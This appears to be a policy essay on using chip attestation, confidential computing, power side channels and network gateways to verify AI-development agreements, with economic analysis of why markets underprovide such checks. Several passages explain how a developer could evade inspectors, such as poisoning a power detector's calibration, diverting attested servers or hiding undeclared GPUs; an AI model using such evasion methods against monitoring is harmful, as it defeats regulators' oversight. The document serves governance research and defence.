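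## What safety verification would need from these products

An inspector has to establish that an AI developer's declared work is what the developer says it is, and that there is no undeclared work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits each task in two. For declared work, the inspector confirms that models and outputs came from the claimed code and data, and that they have the required properties, such as a passing score on a safety test. For undeclared work, the inspector accounts for all use of the known data centres and looks for hidden ones. The system is only about as strong as the weakest of these four checks, because a developer that wants to cheat will target that one. Attestation products help most with declared work and hardly at all with hidden data centres.

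### Proposals since 2023

Much of the later work builds on a 2023 paper by Yonadav Shavit, *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* In Shavit's scheme, AI chips save occasional snapshots of the model they are training. Inspectors visit a random sample of chips and re-run short stretches of the training to see whether they get roughly the claimed result. Harack, Trager and colleagues name this scheme as their main inspiration in the Oxford-led study *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), but note that chips don't yet have the snapshot feature.

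Two American reports followed in 2024. *Secure, Governable Chips*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposed using on-chip mechanisms to manage national security risks. RAND's *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* looked for features that might let the US government exempt some chips from export controls. One idea from RAND's work is offline licensing, in which a chip throttles itself unless it regularly receives a signed licence. According to Baker and colleagues, both reports describe major technical obstacles to making chips tamper-proof. Later that year, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher, 2024) surveyed how countries could check one another's claims under three example policies.

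*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes moving the security features out of the AI chip and into a simpler "guarantee processor", ideally an open-source one. A tamper-proof enclosure would hold this processor and one or more AI chips. The processor would sit between the chips and the outside world, where it could read everything that goes in or out, sign or encrypt what leaves, and optionally enforce rules. An inspector would then have to trust the small processor and the enclosure, but much less of the GPU. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) keeps the processor and the enclosure separate, partly so that different parties can make them. In a treaty, each side could supply one. No chipmaker or cloud provider appears to sell such a device.

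*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes the opposite approach, with thousands of small security blocks spread through the AI chip itself. Each block could stop the computation around it and sign a record of what it had allowed. An owner would have trouble disabling them all, but the design requires new chips, which would take years to build and longer to replace the old ones.

### Five needs

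An outside inspector needs five things from the hardware and the arrangements around it. The table gives a test for each and shows how far late-2026 products pass it.

| Need | Test | Current products |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine hardware | Can every declared chip answer a fresh challenge with a signature that only a genuine chip with known firmware could produce? | Met on recent chips, if nobody has extracted their keys |
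| Knowledge of the workload | Would the evidence change if the machine trained a model instead of serving one? | Partly met |
| Complete count of chips | Would the inspector notice a chip that never reported? | Unmet |
| Resistance to a hostile operator | Would the evidence hold up if the owner had months alone with the machines and chips to spare? | Unmet |
| A verifier both sides accept | Can each side check the result without relying on the other, or on a company the other controls? | Partly met for a national regulator, unmet between rival states |

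NVIDIA and AMD designed device attestation to prove that hardware is genuine, and recent chips can do this. For older chips, Harack and colleagues mention a cheap substitute from the CNAS report. An inspector glues glitter to the chip and photographs the pattern, which is very hard to copy. This identifies the chip but provides no information about its firmware.

Workload attestation can distinguish training from serving only if someone has read the measured software and confirmed that it can't do both. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) repeats an earlier judgement that detailed workload verification is "currently not possible without directly observing customer code or data". The paper also considers TEEs better suited to jobs on a single GPU than to frontier training runs. Blackwell's eight-GPU mode extends TEEs beyond single-GPU jobs, but they are still poorly suited to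 frontier training runs because no mode now on sale protects a cluster of thousands of GPUs as one unit.

The two large studies published in July 2025 differ on how well current chips would resist a hostile operator. Baker and colleagues think the security features in this generation and the next are unlikely to be robust. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. Harack and colleagues call existing confidential computing "extremely useful for verification", though they accept that a capable state might break it. TEE.fail, the cheap memory attack published that October, supports the more pessimistic view, at least where the operator can open the server.

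A regulator that runs its own verifier still depends on NVIDIA's keys and reference values, and taking chips apart wouldn't remove that dependence. According to Harack and colleagues, nobody knows how to image the tens of billions of transistors in a leading chip without destroying the chip, or how to prove that two chips are identical. A state could therefore dismantle dozens of GPUs, find no backdoor, and still not know whether the others had one.

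### A cluster of 10,000 GPUs

Suppose a developer tells a regulator that a cluster of 10,000 B200s, in 1,250 servers, only serves finished models. The regulator enforces a rule against unreported training runs of more than 10^25 operations. If each GPU sustains about 10^15 useful operations a second, the full cluster could reach that limit in

10^25 / (10,000 × 10^15) = 10^6 seconds,

or a little under 12 days. A developer could finish a prohibited run between two monthly inspections.

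The regulator starts with device attestation, sending each GPU a fresh nonce and receiving 10,000 signed reports. If all of them pass, it knows that 10,000 different, genuine GPUs were running firmware released by NVIDIA, and it can compare their identifiers with sales records. A developer could not pass off fake or broken GPUs as working ones while using the real ones elsewhere. But the reports would look the same if the whole cluster were training a model.

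For workload attestation, the developer has to run a confidential VM on every server. Going by Confidential AI's tests, this would slow well-configured serving by about 3%, equivalent to losing the output of 300 GPUs. The regulator would get 1,250 CPU reports, each with a measurement of the software image that the server started. If the regulator has reviewed that image, it can tell that every server started the approved serving software. A server that started a separate training image would fail the check.

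The approved image might still be able to train a model, because serving programs such as vLLM run on general machine-learning libraries that also do training. The CPU's launch measurement covers only what the server loaded at the start. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) gives the example of an administrator who logs in remotely and changes the code after the machine has produced its signed measurement. A developer who diverted 5% of the cluster this way would have 500 GPUs for hidden training and would reach the limit in about seven and a half months.

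The regulator could require an image with no remote login, no way to load new code and no function that changes a model's weights. This would largely meet the second need. However, developers change their serving software often, and someone would have to review each new version before the servers could run it.

A locked image also can't rule out a cluster's use in training, because some training consists largely of inference. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many practice problems, and the developer uses the graded answers to adjust the model's weights. The cluster could generate the answers while a second site adjusted the weights. Every attestation would pass, and the claim that the cluster only serves models would be literally true.

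A developer might also run the approved image only when the regulator sends a challenge, and run a training image the rest of the time. Harack and colleagues suggest challenging the hardware every few seconds. If only software inside the approved VM can answer, a server that stops running the VM will miss several challenges before it can restart it. This works as long as the developer hasn't copied the keys.

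Confidential mode already adds delay between servers, and limits on network traffic would also help. Harack and colleagues cite calculations by Scher and Thiergart that serving models needs very little external bandwidth, so a regulator could cap the traffic without disrupting customers. The same calculations suggest that training methods might also work with little bandwidth, in which case a cap would delay a hidden training run but might not prevent it.

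None of these measures would reveal GPUs that the developer hadn't declared. If it kept another 2,000 in a different building, they would reach the limit in 58 days, and the 10,000 valid reports from the declared GPUs would show no sign of them. The regulator would have to start from sales records and ask why the developer had bought 12,000 GPUs but declared only 10,000. Baker and colleagues propose tracking random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, with inspections to confirm who holds them. Chips that companies have already sold are harder to track, though inspectors might still be able to trace many of them. Location checks would help only with chips that respond to them.

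### Watching the chips from outside

A regulator that doesn't trust the developer's chips can measure their activity from outside. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, attached a probe to the power supply of one H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training from inference and from other computing with 97% accuracy on models that weren't in its training data. Training is easy to recognise mainly because the GPU updates the model's weights at every step, which leaves a distinctive pattern in the current.

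A classifier trained on known ways of hiding training may miss a new one. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) therefore built a detector that learned only what serving and idling looked like on one H200 and flagged everything else. On the test day, it caught all 188 scored episodes in which an operator alternated training with serving, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. That is a very good result for one GPU, but at the same rate a cluster of 10,000 would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour. The workloads also used a small model of 168 million parameters, and Kimpson didn't test an operator who adjusted the hidden training to fool the detector.

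The detector's weak point is that it learns from a recording of permitted work produced by the developer's machines. Kimpson calibrated the alarm threshold on 340 five-second windows, about 28 minutes. Adding 18 windows (90 seconds) of training raised the threshold enough that the detector missed every window of training in one run where training and serving shared the GPU. This caused no extra false alarms that could have warned the inspector. Openly running some training as a test wouldn't have exposed the problem either, because the detector still flagged training that ran alone on the GPU.

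Detection rules based on power measurements can also misclassify other work as training. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested the rules on modelled traces of five loads that weren't training, and each was classified as training at least 97% of the time. One was a simple loop that copied training's rhythm of computing and communicating. An alarm therefore shows that something is running on the schedule of a training run, but it might be a decoy. Under an agreement that allowed only declared work, running an undeclared decoy would itself be a violation, but inspectors could waste a lot of time on decoys if the penalty were small.

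*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring network traffic instead, with a gateway device on every link between a data centre and the outside world. The device would hash all the traffic and send only the hashes to the inspector, while the developer keeps the data. The inspector would then pick some hashes at random, and the developer would have to produce the matching data inside a secure facility. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

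The developer might try to hide messages in the timing of packets or in unused parts of their headers, so the gateway re-times the packets and rewrites those fields. Passive splitters in the optical fibre let each side observe what the other's equipment sends. This design addresses the fifth need better than any attestation product does, because neither side has to trust a processor supplied by the other.

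Cankaya and colleagues have specified the gateway but not built it. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. In the 10,000-GPU example, the gateway wouldn't stop a hidden training run, but it would make the finished model hard to get out over the network. It could also help with the reinforcement-learning gap, because an inspector who sampled the outgoing traffic might find practice problems instead of customers' questions. It wouldn't cover undeclared data centres, and inspectors would still have to make sure that no other cable or radio link left the building.

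### Audits that today's hardware can support

Auditing one model is much easier than proving that a data centre does nothing else. The developer wants to keep its weights secret and the auditor its test questions, so both can withhold their data until the machine passes attestation. The audit also needs only a few machines for a short time, however many other chips the developer owns.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype for auditing models, built at the University of Cambridge. The developer sends an encrypted model to a TEE, and the auditor sends an encrypted test. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox and releases one overall result, with a signed statement that ties the result to hashes of the model and the test. The statement goes into a public log. In the full design, a user who later talks to a model inside another TEE can check that each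 reply comes from the audited model.

The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which use CPUs, so the researchers had to compress an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to fit. The compressed model scored 51.4% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the full-precision model on a GPU. An audit of the compressed model would therefore only approximate an audit of the original. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens a second and the GPU 202. The paper's introduction says the enclave costs 21.7 times as much as GPU inference, but the paper's prices, $5.80 and $0.12 per 100,000 tokens, make it about 48 times. The 21.7 figure matches the cost of a CPU without an enclave. Most of the extra time and cost comes from using CPUs, and a confidential GPU would avoid that part.

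Trask and colleagues did use a confidential GPU in a pilot they published in November 2026. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller and older models, with questions from a reserve set of the AILuminate safety benchmark that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own questions about harmful content in a local context. The AILuminate test ran on one of Google Cloud's confidential H100 machines, and PySyft, software from the non-profit OpenMined, managed the exchange. Both parties check the machine's attestation and upload their material, and the machine runs a program only after both have approved it.

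Approving a program is difficult when part of it is secret. The proposed solution lets each side black out sections of its code, while the machine ensures that those sections call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. An evaluator can then be fairly sure, without reading the developer's secret code, that it isn't copying the questions.

Google's model didn't fully meet this condition, because rewriting it to use only open-source functions would have taken too much engineering. AVERI accepted the arrangement knowing that it couldn't inspect all the code. Google also signed and verified the attestation report, so AVERI had to trust the company it was hiding the questions from. The paper puts the slowdown at less than 5%, but takes that figure from a 2023 NVIDIA post. It reports no slowdown measurement from the pilot and no benchmark scores.

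The pilot shows that a company will load a commercial model into a TEE for outsiders to test. Two years earlier, a trial by OpenMined with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute used GPT-2, a model from 2019, and five rows of test data. Trask and colleagues now consider legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than computing overhead. A regulator could improve on the design by having someone other than the model's owner run the cloud and verify the reports.

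An audit doesn't protect the public if the developer then serves a different model. The log in *Attestable Audits* is meant to prevent this, but it works only if the developer also serves the model from an attested machine. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that none of the four AI vendors it covers gives customers access to NVIDIA's confidential mode through its APIs. Cohere already attaches an attestation to its encrypted service, so the larger companies could probably offer one too.

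Two other prototypes attest to how a service handles its users' requests. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) covers guardrails, which are programs that screen what an AI system does. A TEE signs a measurement of the guardrail together with a hash of the input and the response, so a user can confirm that the guardrail ran on that exchange. The signature doesn't show that the guardrail made the right decision. In *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026), a confidential service can report a user's activity to its provider, but must declare the report in a signed record that the user can read. In a test, the report the provider received exactly matched the declared one. The service starts its model only after the GPU passes attestation, so users rely on the service to check the GPU.

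Protecting weights is the use closest to what sellers already offer. A regulator could require a developer to keep records showing that decryption keys for a dangerous model went only to machines that had passed attestation. The developer and the regulator both want to prevent theft, so the developer has little reason to forge those records, except perhaps to hide a past mistake.

### What a treaty would still require

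Harack and colleagues conclude that states couldn't verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today, but could after about five years of serious effort. In their proposal for verification between two countries, the developer's data centre first produces a cryptographic commitment for each piece of code, data and output. This is a hash that fixes the content without revealing it. Both countries keep the commitments. Later the developer encrypts the files and sends them to a neutral data centre that the two countries have built and secured together. Machines there confirm that the files match the commitments and run the other country's secret tests on them. Only the results leave the building, and the machines then delete the files.

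This method lets the inspecting country test real training data and code, instead of guessing from power use, without the developer having to show them to anyone. It covers only rules that software can check, and it works poorly for AI systems that use the internet while they run, because those systems could carry data in and out.

The commitments could come from confidential computing on the AI chips or from separate network hardware. Existing chips can do confidential computing, but relying on them makes the treaty depend on their security. The network hardware needs more development. Harack and colleagues suggest running both, with independent roots of trust, so that a cheater would have to defeat two systems. They think narrow-purpose add-on hardware could be ready in as little as several months, whereas new features inside AI chips would take years to reach a meaningful share of the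 world's computing.

Baker and colleagues also see advantages in add-on devices, partly because a flaw in the chips themselves would be expensive to fix. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. But add-on devices are imprecise, so a developer might be able to use a small share of its computing for something else without being detected. That share will matter more over time, because training a model of a given ability takes less computing each year. An undetected 5% of the example cluster is 500 GPUs, which might be harmless in the treaty's first year but enough to train a dangerous model a few years later.

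The methods that need the least preparation involve people instead of chips. Baker and colleagues describe whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use, and say that staff interviews have long been used in arms control. Harack and colleagues say a treaty shouldn't depend on either method, because a government could staff a secret project with loyal people and keep everyone else away from inspectors.

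## Whether commercial incentives help or hinder verification

Customers who want to keep secrets have paid for most of the attestation technology that an inspector could use today, and they will probably pay for more. They have little reason to pay for a complete count of a developer's chips, or for hardware that withstands attacks by its owner. The main exception is a company that runs its model on somebody else's machines. How fast the market for this arrangement grows may matter more for verification than any other commercial trend.

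### How sales could help

Customers pay for security engineering that an inspector can reuse. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* attributes the development of confidential computing to demand for better protection of models and data. That demand seems to be growing. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society, ranks confidential computing fourth by importance among ways of improving AI security. It reports that some early customers already insist on confidential computing, and that Microsoft and OpenAI, and Amazon and Anthropic, are working to bring it to their production services. Several of the report's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI labs, but the conflicts of interest they disclose mostly concern testing and auditing.

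Customers steer attestation engineering towards their own needs. Gekker and colleagues note that current efforts focus mainly on inference, although training involves equally sensitive material. That work is least useful to a regulator worried about hidden training runs.

Sales also put chips that can attest into data centres before any law requires it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that makers are producing a growing number of chips without governance features, which will be harder to govern later. If NVIDIA had waited for a treaty before adding attestation to Hopper, inspectors would now face a large stock of chips that couldn't attest. But inspectors also inherit the flaws of early designs. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a chip's built-in cryptography can't be changed, so if researchers break one of its methods,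 the owner has to replace the hardware.

Competition should make attestation cheaper and faster. Microsoft lists no surcharge for it, Cohere includes it in its encrypted service, and NVIDIA has patched serving software to reduce the slowdown. Gekker and colleagues see confidential computing as a possible "race-to-the-top", because a company can prove part of its security to customers instead of only promising it. But chipmakers also compete on speed. NVIDIA left the links between Hopper GPUs unencrypted in its eight-GPU mode to improve performance, and a customer comparing benchmarks would have noticed the extra speed more easily than the missing encryption.

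Some paying customers, especially AI companies that install their models on their own customers' premises, want much of what an inspector wants. Gekker and colleagues write that confidential computing could also let these companies run models on equipment at internet providers. If such deals become a large business, chipmakers will earn money by securing chips against the machine's owner, which they have little incentive to do in the ordinary cloud business.

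The AI company's task is still easier than the inspector's, because the company can withhold the key and doesn't care what the customer does with its other machines. A business customer is also a weaker opponent than a state. Using RAND's scale of security levels, Gekker and colleagues estimate that AI labs could use private money to defend themselves against moderately sophisticated attackers in about a year, and against highly sophisticated ones in two or three. They estimate that protection from a state with a billion-dollar budget would take at least five years and need government support. Commercial buyers would therefore probably stop paying for better security before the hardware was good enough for a treaty between rivals.

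The software that sellers publish could also save inspectors work. NVIDIA's monitoring agent, whose code is open, collects evidence with the same toolkit that confidential computing customers use. NVIDIA says it developed the service with feedback from cloud companies including Lambda and IREN. In its endorsement, Lambda praises the service's alerts about failing hardware and doesn't mention attestation. Operators may therefore install the agent to keep their GPUs running and get a daily firmware check as well. This seems a promising way to spread a feature that few of them would seek out. An inspector who reused the agent would still depend on NVIDIA's verifier and licence.

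### How sales could get in the way

If attestation is optional, buyers who have something to hide won't choose it. According to *Beyond Training*, even Google, which rents out confidential VMs, doesn't offer protected execution through the interface that serves its own Gemini models. As long as buyers can opt out, an inspector can't treat a missing attestation report as a sign of wrongdoing.

Product tiers also leave gaps in verification. NVIDIA's free monitoring service attests only Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, and commercial use of the attestation suite requires a paid licence. A developer planning a prohibited run could use Hopper GPUs, and the missing attestation would look normal because the service doesn't cover them. The hardware gap will shrink as operators replace old chips, although a developer could keep some for such runs.

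Foreign buyers may avoid chips that report on them. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* argues that compulsory tracking would raise doubts about the reliability of American AI technology and push other countries away from it. China's summons to NVIDIA over the H20 shows that such doubts exist there. Chinese buyers may also have another supplier, since Baker and colleagues list Huawei among the chip designers that have built or announced their own forms of confidential computing.

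Buyers' objections to attestation may depend on who receives the report. A Saudi bank might want a signed statement for its own use but worry if the same statement went to the US government. Makers could therefore sell attestation widely without making buyers any more willing to accept foreign inspection.

Protection against tampering by the hardware's owner is the hardest feature to sell, because ordinary cloud customers don't expect the provider's staff to attack the hardware and won't pay much to prevent it. Even a customer alarmed by the TEE.fail attack couldn't get better protection by switching between AMD and Intel, since both exclude physical attacks of this kind from their threat models.

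### Hiding data from a provider that is asked to watch

Some proposals for AI regulation rely on cloud providers to notice dangerous customers, but confidential computing is designed to keep providers from seeing what their customers are running. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) pointed out this difficulty when confidential GPUs had barely reached the market, and predicted a strong industry backlash against rules that weakened customers' privacy.

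The conflict is limited because a provider can learn a lot without reading customers' code or data. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) divides what a provider might observe into levels. Billing records show who rented which machines and for how long. Measurements of the whole cluster show its power use and the traffic between servers. Inside each server, performance counters can show how many instructions a chip executes. The most detailed level is the customer's code and data, which providers don't normally inspect even on ordinary machines.

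Confidential mode hides the code and data and disables the performance counters, but the bills and the power meters remain. The provider can therefore still set an upper limit on a training run. If a customer rents 1,000 H100s for 60 days, and each can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, the customer can't have used more than

1,000 × 10^15 × 60 × 86,400 ≈ 5.2 × 10^24 operations.

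That rules out a single run above 10^25 on those machines, whatever is happening inside them. The customer might have rented more GPUs elsewhere under another name, so the limit is only as reliable as the provider's identity checks. These checks also work in confidential mode, since they need only the details of the order.

Identifying what kind of job a customer is running is less reliable. *Governing Through the Cloud* cites classifiers that distinguished ten AI architectures with 95% accuracy, but says a 5% error rate may be too high when each mistake could mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Those classifiers were trained on measurements from inside the servers, and confidential mode removes some of those measurements.

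Confidential mode hinders verification much more when the danger lies in the content of a job. Someone using a model to plan a cyberattack may need only a few GPUs for an afternoon, and the bill would look like any other customer's. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) suggests that misuse may not always take enough computing to stand out, and that monitoring the content of jobs on rented hardware may first require advances in confidential computing itself.

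Such an advance would put the monitor inside the customer's protected VM, where it would look for agreed signs of misuse and report only those to the provider. Attestation would show the provider that the monitor was running. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* tested a version in which the customer can also read every report. This arrangement could technically satisfy both sides, but a provider that required the monitor would lose privacy-minded customers to one that didn't, so providers would probably adopt it only if a rule applied to all of them. Gekker and colleagues also list a simpler obstacle, which is that companies still lack tools for ordinary debugging inside confidential VMs.

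The privacy that sellers promise is also incomplete. *SoK* (2025), a review of confidential VMs in public clouds, found that providers keep significant control over important components and over attestation itself. For example, they usually supply the virtual firmware, because customers can't write their own or lack the resources to do so. A government could compel a provider to use that control to help with an investigation. Each time this happened, customers would have less reason to buy the product, especially foreign customers, who already worry about US laws that apply to data stored abroad.

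For the largest training runs, the conflict between privacy and monitoring matters only if developers rent the machines, because a developer that owns its data centre has no provider to watch it.

### The chipmaker as seller and judge

NVIDIA sells the GPU and also supplies everything needed to check it, from the key in the chip to the verifier. A bank can tolerate this because NVIDIA's interests don't conflict with the bank's, and NVIDIA would lose a great deal if customers caught it giving false attestation results.

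The incentives are worse when the party under inspection is one of NVIDIA's biggest customers. If researchers showed that a developer had extracted the keys from some of the GPUs it owned, NVIDIA would have to revoke those GPUs' certificates, embarrass a company that might be about to order billions of dollars' worth of chips, and admit that its product had failed. NVIDIA might still act promptly, but a regulator would be relying on its willingness to hurt its own sales, and there seems to be no public case that tests this.

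Concentration has an advantage for governments, though. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes the narrow chip supply chain as worth preserving, because new chips are easier to track when they come from few sources. A US regulator that wanted to change how AI chips attest would also need to persuade or compel only a handful of companies, most of them American. But a Chinese inspector would see reliance on those companies as a reason to distrust every attestation report, which is a serious obstacle to a treaty.

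### Why nobody pays for the inspector's share

Three ideas from economics explain most of the gaps. One is the externality, an effect on people outside a transaction, which Arthur Pigou analysed in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). If a $30,000 GPU loses 3% of its speed in confidential mode, that is like losing $900 of its value. A developer with its own data centre gets little in return, because it has no outside host to protect its data from. If being able to check that GPU were worth $2,000 to the public, turning the mode on would bring a net gain of $1,100, but the developer would still leave it off. The $2,000 is invented, and nobody appears to have estimated the real figure. Gekker and colleagues make the same argument about security against hostile states, where each extra layer of protection costs more and much of the benefit goes to the rest of society.

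Buyers also can't judge how secure the chips are. George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) showed how this kind of ignorance can ruin a used-car market. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad will pay only an average price, so owners of good cars stop selling. Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore applied the idea to software in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006). Suppose one chipmaker spends $500 per chip to make its keys harder to extract, while a rival spends nothing and advertises the same protection. If buyers can't see the difference, they won't pay extra for it, and the first chipmaker recovers none of its $500.

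Attestation lets buyers check for themselves whether a machine's firmware is genuine, but not how hard the chip is to break. Even the checks that exist are too difficult for many buyers, and validating the chain of trust was the most common difficulty in the industry's own survey.

The third idea is versioning, in which a company sells versions of a product at different prices to suit what different buyers will pay. *Damaged Goods* (1996), by Raymond Deneckere and Preston McAfee, describes an IBM laser printer that was the same as a more expensive model except that IBM had slowed it from ten pages a minute to five. Google's percentage surcharge for confidential H100s looks like this kind of pricing. A bank with secrets to protect will pay the surcharge, but a company that only mildly prefers attestation won't, which leaves fewer machines that an inspector could check. Microsoft's prices suggest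 that a provider can do without the surcharge, so this problem may be the easiest to fix.

### Two earlier features: the TPM and web encryption

The closest precedent is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security component in personal computers that records measurements of the software loaded at startup and can sign them for a remote party. An industry group that included Microsoft, Intel and IBM began work on it in 1999. For years, TPMs came mostly in business machines, and Microsoft sold disk encryption, the feature that made best use of them, only in the more expensive editions of Windows Vista.

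The US Defense Department and Microsoft did much to make Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs) common in PCs. In 2007 the department told its purchasing staff to require TPMs in new computers where available. Microsoft required the newer TPM 2.0 in most new Windows 10 machines from July 2016, and in 2021 made it a requirement for running Windows 11. Few people had asked for a TPM, but PC makers couldn't afford to sell computers without Windows.

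Sending signed reports to outsiders, the TPM function that matters most for verification, spread much less. Most owners use the TPM to protect their own disks and passwords, and few send such reports. Ross Anderson and other critics had warned early that the reports would shift control of the PC from its owner to software companies. One exception is the video game *Valorant*, which requires a TPM on Windows 11 to help keep out cheats. Like an inspector, its maker has to deal with hostile owners, but it can refuse to let them play. China developed its own standard, the Trusted Cryptography Module, which supports the prediction that states won't rely on a foreign root of trust.

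Website encryption spread further and faster. Site owners once had to pay for a certificate and install it by hand, so many sites other than online shops and banks went without encryption. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, opened to the public in December 2015 with free certificates that software could install automatically. According to its figures from the Firefox browser, the share of page loads using encryption rose from 58% in June 2017 to 81% in February 2020. Google had already begun to favour encrypted sites slightly in its search results, and from July 2018 its Chrome browser labelled all unencrypted sites "Not secure".

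Free certificates were only part of the cause. Browser makers could also see which sites lacked encryption and make their owners look bad. Certificate companies also sold a more expensive product, "extended validation", which checked the legal identity of a site's owner and earned the site a special mark in the browser. But in 2019 Chrome and Firefox removed the mark from the address bar, after research suggested that users didn't notice it or change their behaviour because of it.

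In both cases a paid feature became standard after whoever controlled access required it or penalised its absence. NVIDIA could do this for AI chips through its drivers, and the large cloud providers could do it through their default settings. However, anyone can see whether a website uses encryption, while nobody outside a private data centre can see whether its GPUs use attestation. Web encryption also benefits both the site and its visitor, so neither has much reason to cheat, whereas an AI developer breaking a rule would have a strong reason to.

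### Remedies

Each remedy works on a different part of the problem.

| Remedy | What it changes | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Public procurement | Makes a buyer pay for benefits to outsiders | Developers that don't need government business |
| Attestation on by default | Takes the first decision away from the buyer | Owners who switch it off or attack the chip |
| Export-licence benefits | Rewards makers and foreign buyers for accepting checks | Domestic developers, and countries barred from buying |
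| Independent verifiers | Ends the maker's role as judge of its own product | Dependence on the keys in the chip |
| Mandates | Removes the buyer's choice and closes gaps between tiers | Chips already sold, and attacks by the owner |

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* recommends that governments require attestation and tamper protection in chips they buy for high-security work, and add both to FedRAMP, the US security standard for cloud services. Because cloud providers often use the same kind of hardware for all their customers, a requirement in government contracts could also improve many of the machines other customers use, much as the Defense Department's order probably helped to spread TPMs. But there is no standard for tamper protection on AI chips, so officials wouldn't know what to ask for. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) suggests subsidised pilots in places such as national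 health systems. These could build experience, but in settings very different from the clusters that train frontier models.

Turning attestation on by default would be the easiest change, if it covered only the GPU's identity and firmware. Making confidential mode the default would be harder, because it badly slows some jobs and blocks tools that engineers need. Defaults mainly influence people who don't care much either way. They would still help an inspector, because an owner who turned attestation off would stand out when almost everyone else had left it on.

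Chipmakers want permission to export more than they want a surcharge. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) suggests that NVIDIA might accept controls on its chips if it could then sell them to customers who are otherwise off limits. The government could also relax its rules for a design in which researchers find no significant bugs, or have the maker pay researchers for the bugs they find. Of all the remedies, this comes closest to rewarding chipmakers for making chips that resist a hostile owner.

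Access to export markets could reward chipmakers for adding better checks, but Congress may soon remove much of that reward. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one of the bills attached to the defence package would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Better checks couldn't earn a maker access to China for those chips during the ban. Offering access in return for checks could still work for the H200, which the United States allows into China case by case, and for other countries where diversion is the main worry. The Chip Security Act's aims would support that use, since Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* begins with the benefits of supplying advanced computing to allies.

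Independent verifiers would judge attestations in place of the chipmaker, but it matters who pays them. Benjamin Edelman studied TRUSTe, a company that websites paid to certify their privacy practices, and found that certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified ones. A verifier that depends on AI developers for its income might be similarly lenient. A regulator could avoid this by charging all developers a fee and using it to pay the verifiers.

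Public logs like those used for web certificates could help supervise a root of trust that nobody can replace. In 2011, intruders at the Dutch company DigiNotar issued false certificates for well-known sites. Google's engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, which requires certificate companies to record what they issue in public logs. Chrome has required it for new certificates since 2018. If NVIDIA had to log every device certificate and reference value in the same way, it couldn't approve special firmware for one customer without leaving a record. The log wouldn't reveal a stolen key, and a rival state would still worry about flaws that NVIDIA had built in.

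Of the remedies listed, only a mandate reaches a developer with its own data centre, no government contracts and no interest in exports. *The Closing Window* recommends either funding research into chip monitoring or requiring makers to provide it, and says the monitoring must withstand attacks by states. Requiring a feature by law is much easier than requiring that level of security. Makers who gain nothing from securing chips against their owners would have a reason to meet the wording of the law at the lowest cost. A useful mandate would therefore need independent teams to attack the chips and publish their findings.

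### The industry's objections

SIA (2026), a statement by the chip industry's trade association, opposes "blanket mandates" for on-chip mechanisms. It argues that rushing complex and costly features into law "risks undermining global trust in American semiconductor technologies". The industry also objects that many secure data centres have no internet connection, so their chips couldn't answer a remote query, and that a demonstration on a few machines is little evidence of how a mechanism would work on tens of millions. Trade groups would prefer that the National Institute of Standards and Technology test any technology before Congress requires it, and that export enforcers get more money in the meantime.

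These objections target location tracking and are weaker against attestation, which NVIDIA already sells and runs daily on its customers' newer GPUs. The demand for testing at scale is reasonable, but the Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls it a "Catch-22" because the industry opposes the deployment that would provide the evidence. A staged rule could avoid this problem by starting with new chips in the largest clusters. Isolated data centres could keep signed reports for an inspector to collect in person, although old reports prove less than fresh ones.

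Companies that support the Chip Security Act have commercial interests too. GeoComply, which sells location checks, signed a letter supporting the act, according to NBC News.

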